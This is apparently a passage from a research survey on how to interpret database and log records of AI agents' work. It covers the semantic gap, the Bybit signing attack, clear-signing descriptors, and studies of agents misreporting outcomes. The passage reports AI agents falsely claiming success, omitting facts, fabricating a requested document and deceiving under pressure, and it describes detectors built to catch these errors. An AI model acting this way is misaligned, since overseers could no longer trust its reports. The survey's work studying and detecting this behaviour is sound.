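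The survey separates two problems that researchers had been calling by one name. The *weak semantic gap* is the engineering problem of building tools that can read an honest guest's memory. This takes work because a new version of Linux appears every two or three months and may rearrange the fields the tools read, but Jain and colleagues considered the problem largely solved. The *strong semantic gap* is the security problem of reading a guest that may be trying to mislead the monitor. A tool can do very well on the weak gap without making progress on the strong one, which they considered open.

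*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a monitor can reduce its dependence on the guest. Its monitor is for a type of virtual machine whose owner does not trust the hypervisor either, and it sits in a separate, protected layer. It still takes the positions of the fields from the guest kernel's own build, but it starts its searches from processor registers. One register holds the address of the code that the processor runs when an interrupt or error occurs. A kernel can write to this register, so the paper's claim that the guest cannot forge it is too strong. But the processor will use whatever address the register holds, so a false value would change how the machine runs as well as what the monitor reads. This makes the register much better evidence than a label that nothing else uses.

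In a test on a simulated processor, the monitor's list of processes exactly matched the guest's own list when the guest was clean. When malware hid a process from users inside the guest, the monitor's list still included it. But the malware had left the kernel's internal list intact, so the test provides little evidence about guests that falsify that list.

### How far the argument applies to agents

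The argument against relying on the guest has four premises: raw records do not contain their own meaning, the monitor gets that meaning from the guest, the guest may supply the wrong meaning, and nobody else checks it. These premises don't all hold equally well for agents.

Raw records need outside meaning in both cases, as the refund's amount in cents illustrates.

Whether the meaning comes from the agent depends on its job. The shop's support agent uses an order system that developers designed. They decided that the amount column holds cents and that a row in the refunds table represents a refund, and the agent can't change those decisions by issuing a refund. A guest kernel, by contrast, defines its own structures. A coding agent is much more like the kernel, because it may create the tables, choose the column names and write the software that fills them.

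Even the support agent can write text that ends up in the records. Agents write commit messages (the notes that accompany saved changes to code), file names, code comments, status fields and entries in "reason" columns. Once saved, this text appears beside facts that other software produced, with the same timestamps and in the same format. Suppose the shop's customers table has a column for the reason behind each change, and the agent enters "customer request" when it changes the email address in row 7. An interpreter that reads the whole row may tell the manager, "The customer's email address was updated at their request." The database shows that the address changed, but the claim that the customer requested it comes from the agent's own report.

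Even an honest agent will record the wrong reason if it misreads a note on the order as a request from the customer. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' descriptions of their own code changes are wrong. A pull request is a proposed change to code together with a description of it. Their program scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents, partly by checking whether the kinds of file named in the description had changed. It flagged 1.7% as clear mismatches, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. People then classified 432 partial or clear mismatches, and in 45.4% of them the description claimed changes that the agent had not made.

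The 1.7% is a rough figure. On 600 pull requests the researchers had labeled by hand, the program found 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the mismatches it flagged were real. It also can't detect a description that names the right files but misstates what changed in them. Still, most of the descriptions were probably not badly wrong, so an interpreter that ignored them all would lose a lot of useful information. The interpreter needs to include them but present them as the agent's claims.

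Repetition of a claim is weak evidence when every copy has the same source. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5% of its tasks and writes what it believes in both the reason column and its closing message. Both are then wrong in the same 5% of tasks, whereas two independent accounts with that error rate would both be wrong in only 0.25%. A manager who finds that the closing message agrees with the reason column has therefore learned almost nothing, even though the column is part of the database. A contradiction is more informative, because at least one account must be wrong.

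### Who wrote each field, and who enforces it

The remaining premise, that nobody checks what the agent supplies, needs to be examined field by field. Suppose the support agent issues refunds by giving the shop's software an order number and an amount, and edits customer details through a separate form. The software fills in everything else.

| Field | Who supplied the value | What the software enforces | What the field establishes |
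|---|---|---|---|
| Refund: order 1187 | Agent | The order must exist | Which order the refund is attached to |
| Refund: amount 4200 | Agent | It can't exceed what the customer paid | How much the shop will ask the provider to pay |
| Order: status "refunded" | Shop's software | The agent can't set it directly | A refund row exists |
| Ledger: two entries of 4200 | Shop's software | Debits must equal credits | The bookkeeping agrees with the refund row |
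| Payout request: state "queued" | Shop's software | The agent can't set it directly | The shop has queued a request |
| Session: last_seen | Server's clock | The agent can't set it directly | When the session was last active |
| Customer: email | Agent | It must have the form of an email address | Where the shop will send messages |
| Customer: reason "customer request" | Agent | Nothing | The agent gave this reason |

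The agent supplied both the amount and the reason, but the amount is much better evidence because the shop's software will use it to request the payout. If the agent enters 2400 by mistake, the shop will request $24, so the field is accurate about what the system will do, even if that isn't what the manager wanted. The same is true of the email address. The software doesn't use the reason column, so the refund would go through unchanged whatever the column contained.

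The shop's software wrote the ledger entries, but it copied the $42 figure from the agent's request. The entries show that the software recorded the refund, but they aren't independent evidence that $42 was the right amount.

As with application events, much of this no longer holds if the agent can bypass the shop's software and write to the database directly. An interpreter therefore needs to know what permissions the agent had as well as what the columns mean.

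A constraint makes an agent's entry good evidence by ruling out some situations in which the agent could otherwise have made it. If the database rejects any refund larger than the original payment, an accepted refund of $42 shows that the customer had paid at least $42. This holds only if the rule was in force at the time and the agent couldn't disable it. Acceptance also shows only that the entry satisfied the rule. The email check accepts d.reyes@example.net whether the address belongs to the customer or to a stranger.

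*Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) studies this limit in security checks. When a system accepts a file or message, its checks establish some facts about it. A gap exists if those facts do not imply everything the system needs to use it safely. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, a valid signature showed that an update carried the company's approval, but not that the company had built it from the intended source code. Kim and colleagues analyzed 75 real incidents with this pattern, after excluding six others in which the check was missing or broken. The collection therefore illustrates the problem but cannot show how often sound checks leave such a gap.

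Confirmation from an outside party can establish facts that a constraint can't. If the shop emails a link to the customer's old address and the customer clicks it to approve the new address, the shop has evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent reported. A notice from the payment provider is similar evidence about the payout. This works only if the agent can't write the confirmation itself. If the agent copies a provider's reference number into a notes field, the interpreter has to look up that number with the provider before relying on it.

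The agent can also help with its own checking. Jain and colleagues describe *paraverification*, from a system called InkTag, in which an untrusted operating system has to give the hypervisor evidence that it handled a program's request correctly. When the operating system changes the program's memory, it identifies the request the change is meant to fulfill. The hypervisor already has the request from the program, so it can compare the two without trusting the operating system. For row 7, the shop could require the agent to attach the number of the message in which the customer asked for the new address. The interpreter would fetch that message from the mail system and check its sender and contents. This check would easily catch a wrong number, but it would still depend on the message really having come from the customer.

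### What the Bybit signers approved

A similar problem occurs with cryptocurrency wallets, where people approve a change before it happens. On February 21, 2025, the exchange Bybit was making a routine transfer from a *cold wallet*, which keeps funds offline, to one connected to the internet. Bybit (2025) reported that an attack had "masked the signing interface" and that the exchange had lost over 400,000 units of ether and a related token, worth more than $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

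The wallet was a *smart contract*, a program stored on a blockchain, and required approval from at least three people. The approvers used a web page run by another company, Safe. In a later press release, Bybit (2025) said that attackers had obtained a Safe developer's credentials, and that outside investigators had found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the signers would have seen. They infer that the web page showed the intended transfer. This fits Bybit's post that the interface had displayed the correct address, quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). But the data sent for signing would give the attackers control of the wallet. The signers' own devices received that data. Depending on the model, they either displayed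 it in a form few people could interpret or couldn't display its contents at all. Rivas and colleagues do not know which devices the signers used.

All three people relied on the same web page to explain what they were signing, so their approvals were not independent checks, and one false explanation was enough to get all three. Their signatures were valid but showed only that the holders of three keys had approved certain bytes.

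EIP-712, a standard for readable signing, already let wallets show the named fields of a message instead of one long code. But one field in this message contained an instruction to another contract, and the standard doesn't provide a way to decode nested instructions. The signer would have seen the field's name followed by unreadable data. Decoding the instruction by its name wouldn't have been enough either, because the attackers had given their function the same form as an ordinary token transfer.

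### Published descriptions and who vouches for them

*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard format for files that describe what a contract's functions do. It predates the theft by a year and is still officially a draft. In its simplest example, a description file takes four steps to turn a call to a token's transfer function into a sentence.

1. The wallet checks that the call is going to one of the contract addresses listed in the file. If it isn't, the wallet must not use the file.
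2. It matches the function being called to an entry in the file, which contains the template "Send {value} to {to}".
3. It formats each value. For a token with six decimal places, the raw number 42000000 becomes 42, followed by the token's symbol.
4. It puts the values into the template. If any of them can't be formatted, it falls back to a fixed label, "Send", and lists the fields separately.

This is lifting by a rule written in advance, and the list of addresses specifies which contracts the rule applies to. The list prevents someone from attaching a harmless description of one contract to a different contract that uses the same function name.

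Castillo and colleagues expect application developers to write these description files because developers know their own contracts best, but a dishonest developer would then be describing their own dishonest contract. The standard leaves others to vet the files. In *EIP-7730*, the online discussion of the proposal, one participant writes, "Descriptor is just data. Trust comes from attestation." An attestation here is a reviewer's signed statement that a description is accurate.

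In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) announced a public registry on this basis in May 2026, with the Ethereum Foundation as its steward, and named the Bybit theft among the losses the standard is meant to prevent. Anyone can submit a description, independent reviewers attest to it, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Someone other than the contract's developer therefore checks the meaning before a user relies on it. Reviewers can still make mistakes, and participants in the discussion disagree about what a wallet should do when that happens. One view is that it should just stop using a description once its attestation has been withdrawn. Another is that it should also tell the user that reviewers removed the description as malicious, since a missing description might otherwise look like an ordinary gap.

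Some of the words a wallet shows can still come from the contract itself. A worthless token's contract can return the symbol of a well-known token, and a wallet that displays that symbol will describe the action correctly but name the wrong asset. Castillo and colleagues therefore require wallets to warn about names they can't verify, and recommend showing the full address beside any name.

It's uncertain whether the standard would have stopped the Bybit theft. The standard can handle nested instructions by looking for a second description that covers the inner call. The attackers' contract would presumably have had no reviewed description, so the device might have shown a short code instead of a sentence. That would have been a useful warning to people who normally saw sentences, but Bybit's signers were used to approving data they couldn't read.

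The shop could divide the work in the same way. A developer would describe what each table and column means, a colleague would review the description, and the interpreter would use only reviewed descriptions. The support agent would then have no part in defining what the refund rows mean. A coding agent that changes the refunds table might also draft the new description, but someone else would have to compare it with the code before the interpreter used it.

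## How agents' own reports go wrong

An independent interpreter is only worth having if it avoids errors that the agent's own report would contain. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's support agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card, while the database has no record of one. An interpreter with access to the database would catch that error, but whether it would catch others depends on what causes them.

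### What coding agents misreport

The most detailed evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents' work reports, which uses SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already marked 1,221 cases in this collection where agents misreported their own work. Yang and colleagues kept the cases in which the developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each claim with the session records and could establish what was wrong with 339 of them. The records were inconclusive for another 56.

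| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, though no test had isolated that component |
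| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, which had closed over an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories.

Overstated success takes three forms. In 110 claims, part of the requested work was missing. In 71, the work failed under a condition in which the report had said it would work. For example, an agent raised a search service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the web page still requested 100. In the other 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

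In most of these examples, the agent had done real work and the tests and pushes it mentioned had happened, but it drew the wrong conclusions from them.

The 69.3% is a share of the errors that a developer noticed and an agent admitted. Developers probably notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation, so the mix among all errors could be quite different. The finding that 37.24% of reports contain an unfaithful claim comes from a separate random sample, in which 100 of the 162 affected reports had two or more such claims.

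Some of these claims were unsupported but may have been true, but the count also leaves out claims that the annotators couldn't resolve or didn't extract. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and companies' private work may differ.

### Checking a report against the session's records

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a complete report along with the conversation and tool records that came before it. Guided by the four categories, the model picks out checkable claims, compares each with the records and returns a verdict with its evidence. The baseline was the same model with the same material and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

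FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06% on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The baseline's figures were 60% and 79%. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the categories and how much from the rest of the procedure. The researchers measured correctness against their own annotations, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector.

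Some false alarms come from requiring too much proof. In one session, a standard installation command that normally creates a lock file succeeded in a folder that had none. The agent reported that the command had created the file. The annotators accepted this claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterward.

The detector's larger limits come from its design. It starts from the claims in the report, so it would pass a report that described the refund correctly but omitted the new email address. It also reads the records of the agent's session, which may not include the state of the system the agent changed. If the order system incorrectly showed the agent that the provider had paid, the detector would have no better source to check against.

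### How often "done" means done

An agent's claim that it completed a task is easier to score than a full report. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Both attempted the same 361 tasks, and the benchmark's checks determined which attempts succeeded.

| | Agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
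|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Completion claims | 331 | 214 |
| Share of claims that were right | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Times the agent declared failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success in 64 of them. Its claims were right 88% of the time when it stopped within ten steps but only 41% of the time after more than fifty. The study counted a task as solved only if the agent scored at least 0.99, so some of the failures were near misses.

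Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability removed the agent's willingness to report trouble. Their comparison can't establish this because the two agents had different instructions, which may explain the result. The stronger agent was told to use the command for declaring failure only for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and not to second-guess an earlier stage of the system, which had already judged whether each task was possible. (Another passage contradicted this by telling it to declare failure as soon as a task seemed impossible.) The earlier stage correctly refused 20 impossible tasks but let seven through. In four of those seven, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and then deferred to the earlier verdict.

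Unfamiliar interfaces make completion claims less reliable. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 149 tasks across ten websites, using a normal version of each site and six altered ones. In one alteration, some buttons needed a double click instead of the usual single click, with no notice on the page. The average share of intermediate checks that agents passed fell from 54.3% to 26.2%, but their claims of success fell much less. When the click rules changed, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

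That ratio can rise just because successes become rare, even if the agent also makes fewer claims. The gap is still a practical problem. If the shop redesigned its refund form to require a second click, an agent that clicked once might report a refund that the system never recorded.

*RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks, found similar behavior in newer models than those in StressWeb, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9% of its failed attempts.

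### Possible causes

These figures show how often reports are wrong but seldom why. Five causes are plausible, and more than one can contribute to the same error.

| Possible cause | How it could affect a report on the refund | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of access to the outcome | The agent can't see whether the provider paid | Experiments show that a way to check the outcome reduces false claims for some models |
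| Misreading of evidence | The agent sees "pending" and reports a completed refund | Agents overlook visible failures, for unknown reasons |
| Inference from a step to its result | The agent queued a payout, so it reports that the customer has the money | The error is well documented, but the reasoning behind it is largely conjecture |
| Omission | The agent reports the refund and leaves out the new email address | It happens, but its frequency and motives are unclear |
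| Pressure to appear successful | The agent knows the refund failed and reports success | Pressure can cause false reports, but its share in ordinary work is conjecture |

Agents' reports can be wrong because the agents cannot see the results of their actions, and the best evidence for this comes from giving them a way to check. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compares matched runs with and without a check that the requested result holds. The check reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on average across 144 pairs. The reduction was larger, 0.52 across 27 pairs, in tasks where only part of the requested effect had occurred. The check made no difference for a GPT model that already reported cautiously.

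Advani's comparison of customer-service tasks supports this. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the system, the agent falsely claimed success in 45% and 48% of failures. In the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, it did so in 3% of failures. Advani treats this as an observation, not proof of a cause, because telecom was the only set of tasks with such a customer and it differed in other ways too.

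An agent without access can still report honestly, though. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values with a tool that never returned a usable one. None of the model's answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were dishonest when it reported "ok" and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". Dishonest answers included unsupported values and false excuses, such as a made-up restriction on the model's access.

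Across all the kinds of failure, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. The rate fell to 0.87% when the researchers added one sentence requiring the model to write whether the lookup was OK or FAILED before answering. The value was still unavailable, so the improvement came from prompting the model to consider failure. This matters for the refund because an order system might well return "ok" after only queuing a payout.

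Agents also misread evidence they have, either by drawing the wrong conclusion from it or by ignoring it. *RUIBench* tested this by showing a fresh judge the last camera images the agent received before falsely claiming success. The judge recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model in a new conversation, so the model could often recognize failures it had missed as the agent. A judge that called every attempt a failure would also score well, so the judge's false-alarm rate matters too.

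Why the agents missed it is much less clear. A long conversation may have distracted them, or they may never have considered whether the task had failed. They made most of the false claims without looking at the scene again. In a case from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent gave a final answer that contradicted an explicit "pending" status on the same page. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes three agents that noticed a discrepancy, blamed something outside their work, and then failed the test they had explained away.

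Inferring a step's result from the step itself accounts for the 56 claims about intermediate results that Yang and colleagues found, including the one about the plugin that hung. Their method can show that the evidence doesn't support a claim, but not why the agent made it. Advani's results for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, offer a clue. In its written reasoning, the model argued that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. However, this is one model, and its written reasoning may not reflect what produced the claim. The double-click test fits the same explanation, since one click is normally enough, but agents that had given up could behave the same way.

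Checking each step doesn't close this gap. A robot can place every object successfully and still not complete the task. *RUIBench* added automatic checks on whether the robot had grasped or placed an object, and told the agent about failed actions. The agent still claimed completion in 81.2% of failed attempts, down from 87.5% without this feedback.

Omissions are harder to count because there is no false sentence to mark. *AgentDecept* (2026) treats an omission as concealment only if the agent knew the information, it mattered, and the user would reasonably come away with a false understanding without it. A report that omits row 7 might be concealment, or the agent might have considered the new address too minor to mention. Kaya and colleagues' count of reports that missed or denied database damage doesn't separate these possibilities. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only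 for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

Experimental evidence shows that pressure can change an agent's report. *DecepEval* (2026) compares neutral instructions with ones that push the agent toward reporting success. Deception was more common under pressure in all three kinds of task. In one case, the pressuring instructions warned of an immediate penalty for honestly reporting that the code was unchanged. Under the neutral instructions, the agent truthfully reported that it hadn't delivered the work.

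Agents can also produce false evidence when no such threat is obvious. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that failed to obtain a document, wrote one themselves and saved it under the requested name. A file record would show that the requested file existed, so interpreting the record correctly would require tracing where the file's contents came from.

Training might create a constant pressure of this kind. *EnvOpt* (2026) gives an example of two agents that failed at the same step and later completed the task. One had admitted the failure and the other had claimed a delivery that never happened, but both received full reward because the scoring program checked only the final state. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards for working code and confident completion may explain why inaccurate self-reports make up a growing share of the problems they found. This remains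 a hypothesis, because they couldn't determine a cause for about 48% of the inaccurate self-reports and had no data comparing training methods.

An agent's behavior alone often fits several explanations. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that agents in simulated environments sometimes reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task. The false refusals in AgentRelBench are similarly ambiguous, though those reports made the agent look cautious instead of successful.

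## Whether a language model reading the records repeats those errors

Suppose the shop gives the seven rows to a language model and asks what the support agent did. The model did not issue the refund, and it can see the new email address that the agent's report might omit. It may still write "The customer received a $42 refund", as a careless agent would, because that is what usually follows from rows like these. The case against using a language model as the interpreter generalizes from this example:

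1. The records lack some of the information that an interpreter needs to say what the changes amount to.
2. A language model fills the gap with whatever is usual in similar cases.
3. Agents' own reports go wrong in the same way.
4. Therefore, a language model that interprets the records brings back the errors that the records should have prevented.

The argument is partly right. Its first premise is true of nearly any record, but the second depends on what else the model can consult, and the third covers only some of the ways self-reports fail.

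### How much a record leaves open

The five variants of the refund all leave the same rows, which establishes the first premise in principle. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often such gaps matter in practice. In this study, language models were given code changes and used to write commit messages and review comments that point out problems in the code. The models were given only a diff, with the changed lines and some of the surrounding code.

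Two of the researchers labeled 1,596 of these texts by hand. They marked a text "unsure" if they could not judge it without more facts about the project. Depending on the model, they were unsure about 6% to 16% of the commit messages and 22% to 43% of the review comments. A model with the same diff could only have guessed at those facts. An interpreter that could open the rest of the project would have to guess less often, as would the shop's interpreter if it could read the payment provider's notices.

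### Describing a change and judging it

The models also made many errors that anyone could see from the diff.

| Share of texts, across three models | Commit messages | Review comments |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or off-task text, in total | 14–22% | 43–47% |
| Conflicts with the code change | 13–20% | 24–27% |
| Contradicts itself | 0.4–2% | 2–14% |
| Does something other than the task | 0–0.4% | 1–17% |

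These rates are out of date. The largest of the three models had eight billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model for the task and left out commercial models because of the cost. The labels were also hard to assign. In the second of two practice rounds, the annotators' agreement beyond chance was only 0.56 for review comments and 0.38 for commit messages, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

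The difference between the two tasks is more likely to last, because it comes partly from the tasks themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewing is harder because a reviewer has to find problems that aren't directly visible in the changed lines. In one example, the change added the argument "false" to a function call. The model ignored this and recommended passing another argument that both the old and the new code already passed. Asking for a review comment also implies that there is something to comment on, which may lead a model to invent a problem.

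Part of the difference, though, arose because the two larger models often wrote a description, such as "This is a temporary fix," where the task called for a review. The annotators counted this as an error even if the description was true. If we count only conflicts with the code, the error rates are 24% to 27% for reviews and 13% to 20% for commit messages, so reviews still had more errors, but by a smaller margin.

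The model also wrote some incorrect descriptions. For example, it described a change that added support for protocol versions below 3 as a fix for version 3.

A single word can turn an interpreter's description into a judgment. "The agent changed the customer's email address" follows from row 7, but replacing "changed" with "corrected" implies that the old address was wrong, which no row shows. "Updated" is only slightly safer, since many readers would take it to mean that the customer has a new address.

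### Turning audit logs into stories

Logs of system calls are a harder test than code diffs because they are much further from the language of the finished description. *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) presents a five-step system that turns such logs into reports on slow, stealthy attacks.

1. A neural network trained on normal activity picks out unusual processes, files and network connections. A program then links them into small graphs of what acted on what.
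2. The program turns each graph into sentences in order of time. If a process reads the same file repeatedly within a second, it writes one sentence with a count.
3. A language model lists the *indicators* in each graph, meaning the files, processes and addresses that point to an attack. The program deletes any indicator that does not occur in the graph.
4. The model writes a report on each graph and merges the reports into one, organized by the stages of an attack.
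5. The model chooses the most important address, process and file. The program fetches more records about each of them, and the model adds what it finds to the report.

When instead asked for the whole report in a single prompt, the model often invented entities, including a file called "malicious.exe". With the staged design and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the reports for six machines contained 42 of 57 known indicators and 28 of 37 attack stages.

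Aly and colleagues write that their design fully mitigates these inventions. The check in step 3 stops the model from listing a file that doesn't exist, but it doesn't test whether the model describes a real file's purpose correctly. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies several errors of this kind in the published reports for one of the machines. The reports treated vmstat, a standard tool that displays memory and processor use, as reconnaissance by an attacker, lsof, which lists open files, as possible theft of data, and a routine backup of package information as an attempt to gain higher privileges. All of these programs had run, so their names would pass the check.

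This is good evidence for the second premise. The model had no information about what was normal on that machine, so it relied on general knowledge, where these tools probably often appear in descriptions of attacks. So "what is usual" means what is usual in the model's training data, which may be quite unusual where the records come from.

Zheng and colleagues then supplied the missing information with a system called ANCHOR. It gives the model profiles of normal behavior from a period without attacks, a set of rules about risky file access, and a running summary of what the model has already confirmed. The model first labeled vmstat's activity suspicious, then changed the label to "likely benign" after receiving the tool's normal profile.

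On the main test data, which had 16 known indicators, the model found 7 from the selected log entries alone and placed 2 in the correct attack stage. With the added local context, it found 14 and placed 6 correctly. GPT-4o-mini and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash got identical scores with the full system, so the added context mattered more here than the choice between these two models. But 16 indicators is a small sample, and the system did much worse on data from Android devices, finding 3 of 14 indicators in one set and 7 of 18 in another.

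The second premise therefore describes what a model does when it lacks local knowledge. Some of that knowledge is easy to provide. For example, the shop could tell the model that its software sets an order to "refunded" as soon as a refund row exists. The model would then not have to guess what the status means, although it still couldn't tell whether the bank had accepted the money.

### False alarms and suggestive names

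Models reading the same log can differ in how often they raise false alarms. In one task of AuditBench, a benchmark by Anand and colleagues, five models from 2025 had to decide whether stretches of about 400 log entries contained an attack. In the part taken from a large public data set, all five recognized all five attacks. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each raised false alarms on 12 of the 145 harmless stretches (8%), Llama 4 Maverick on 24 (17%), Gemini 2.5 Flash on 115 (79%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 116 (80%).

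When the models identified an attack correctly, another language model rated their explanations 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5 on average, depending on the task.

Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised, and in 18 of them the models relied heavily on names. One involved a scheduled task named "clear_logs" that ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat. GPT-5 said the file's name "implies deletion of security log archives", which is a reasonable suspicion but not evidence of what the file did. Four of the 19 were ambiguous even to the researchers, who would have needed outside information to be sure the activity was harmless.

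Ghosh, Klair and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation*. They argue that a model's account of an attack may come from what it already knows about familiar file names, with little reasoning about what the files did. Their system asks a model what each program or file is for. If the model doesn't recognize the name, the system estimates the purpose from known items that interact with the rest of the computer in similar ways.

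To test this, they replaced some of the names with random strings. Three other models still judged the model's reasoning about attackers' methods mostly correct, with scores above 0.8, and its summaries stayed similar in wording. But some of the new summaries included only about 70% of the methods named in the original. The test shows that behavior can partly replace names in a system designed to use behavior. It doesn't show how well a model would perform without that design. Two summaries can also be similar in wording but disagree about an important fact.

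The same problem could affect the refund. A model that sees a table called "refunds" will naturally treat each row as a refund. If the shop's developers used that table for refund requests, including ones that a supervisor later rejects, the model would wrongly describe every rejected request as a refund. An experienced accountant who was new to the shop might make the same mistake.

Better prompts can reduce such errors. Anand and colleagues rewrote theirs to describe attackers' usual methods and common harmless activity in more detail, and GPT-5 mini's F1 score for finding data theft rose from 0.12 to 0.62 on the same logs. Some of this gain may not carry over to new logs, because the researchers looked at false alarms from a few of the test scenarios while revising the prompts. The new prompts also made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly worse at deciding whether an attack had happened.

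### Which causes of error carry over

The models reading audit logs tended to report attacks that did not happen, whereas agents reporting on their own work tend to claim success that did not happen. These errors are opposite in that respect, although the third premise treats them as the same. A plausible explanation for both is that a model tends to report what its task suggests happened. If so, an interpreter that the shop asks to "summarize the refund" would be biased toward reporting a refund, and one that it asks to "look for unauthorized changes" would be biased toward reporting some.

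The five possible causes of error in self-reports also carry over to different degrees.

| Cause | Does it affect a model reading the records? |
|---|---|
| Lack of access to the outcome | Only if the records also end before the outcome |
| Misreading of evidence | Yes, but a fresh reader often notices what the agent missed |
| Inference from a step to its result | Yes, because many records contain only steps |
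| Omission | Yes, if the description is much shorter than the record |
| Pressure to appear successful | Mostly no, unless the interpreter's instructions or training favor a good result |

An interpreter can gain the most from its access to records. The support agent writes its report at 14:02 and stops. An interpreter can run again the next day, or after the 30 days in which a bank may return the money, and read records that did not exist when the agent finished. It can also read records that the agent never saw.

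The research on self-reports is evidence against the skeptic's concern about misreading. Yang and colleagues' detector caught most of the unfaithful claims it examined, and the fresh judge in *RUIBench* recognized most of the failures that agents had reported as successes. But both had a specific claim to check. Deciding what to write about records without one is a more open task, and Vineis and colleagues' small model did badly at it.

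It is harder to assess whether a model would infer results from steps, because the studies of audit logs don't measure how often a model reports a completed effect when the log contains only an attempt. But inferring a purpose from a file's name is a similar unsupported inference, so there is little reason to expect a model to avoid this error.

### Omission and length

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured omission directly. They had a coding agent work through 37 programming tasks in four stages: investigating the problem, fixing it, running tests and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model picked facts, such as failed attempts and decisions, from the full record of the agent's work and wrote a question about each. Another copy of the model then answered the questions using different sets of material.

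| What the reader had | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

When asked, the agent answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so it had access to nearly all the facts that its reports left out. In one task, it found that a password change could cause a server error on some websites when the user next visited from another device, but its reports never conveyed this. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, readers of the reports still scored 35 points lower after the final stage than readers of the full record.

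Two people who examined a sample attributed most of the gap (55% and 59%) to facts that the report mentioned without enough detail to answer the question, and most of the rest (42% and 34%) to facts that it did not mention at all. Adding a bare mention of a fact to a report did not improve readers' scores, but adding the evidence behind it raised them by 19 points. The line "customer details updated" in a refund report has the same weakness, because a reader couldn't tell from it that password resets will now go to another address.

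Xu and colleagues tested whether a better-informed writer would leave out less by having a model rewrite a subset of the reports with the full record in front of it, at about the same total length. Readers scored 67.2% with the original reports and 75.5% with the rewritten ones. They still couldn't answer about a quarter of the questions, even though the rewriter had all the information it needed. This suggests that much of the omission comes from compressing a long record into a short text, which any interpreter has to do.

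Length is not the only possible explanation, since the rewriter may have judged the same things worth including as the agent did. A separate experiment, on other checkpoints, kept the original reports and added a summary at the end. An ordinary summary of about 1,600 characters raised the score only from 51.2% to 51.8%. Summaries that focused on the kinds of fact reports usually omit raised it to 56.4% at about 1,500 characters and 68.6% at about 5,700, although these two figures cover slightly fewer cases. Both length and instructions mattered in this experiment, but the same kind of instruction made no detectable difference in the equal-length rewrites.

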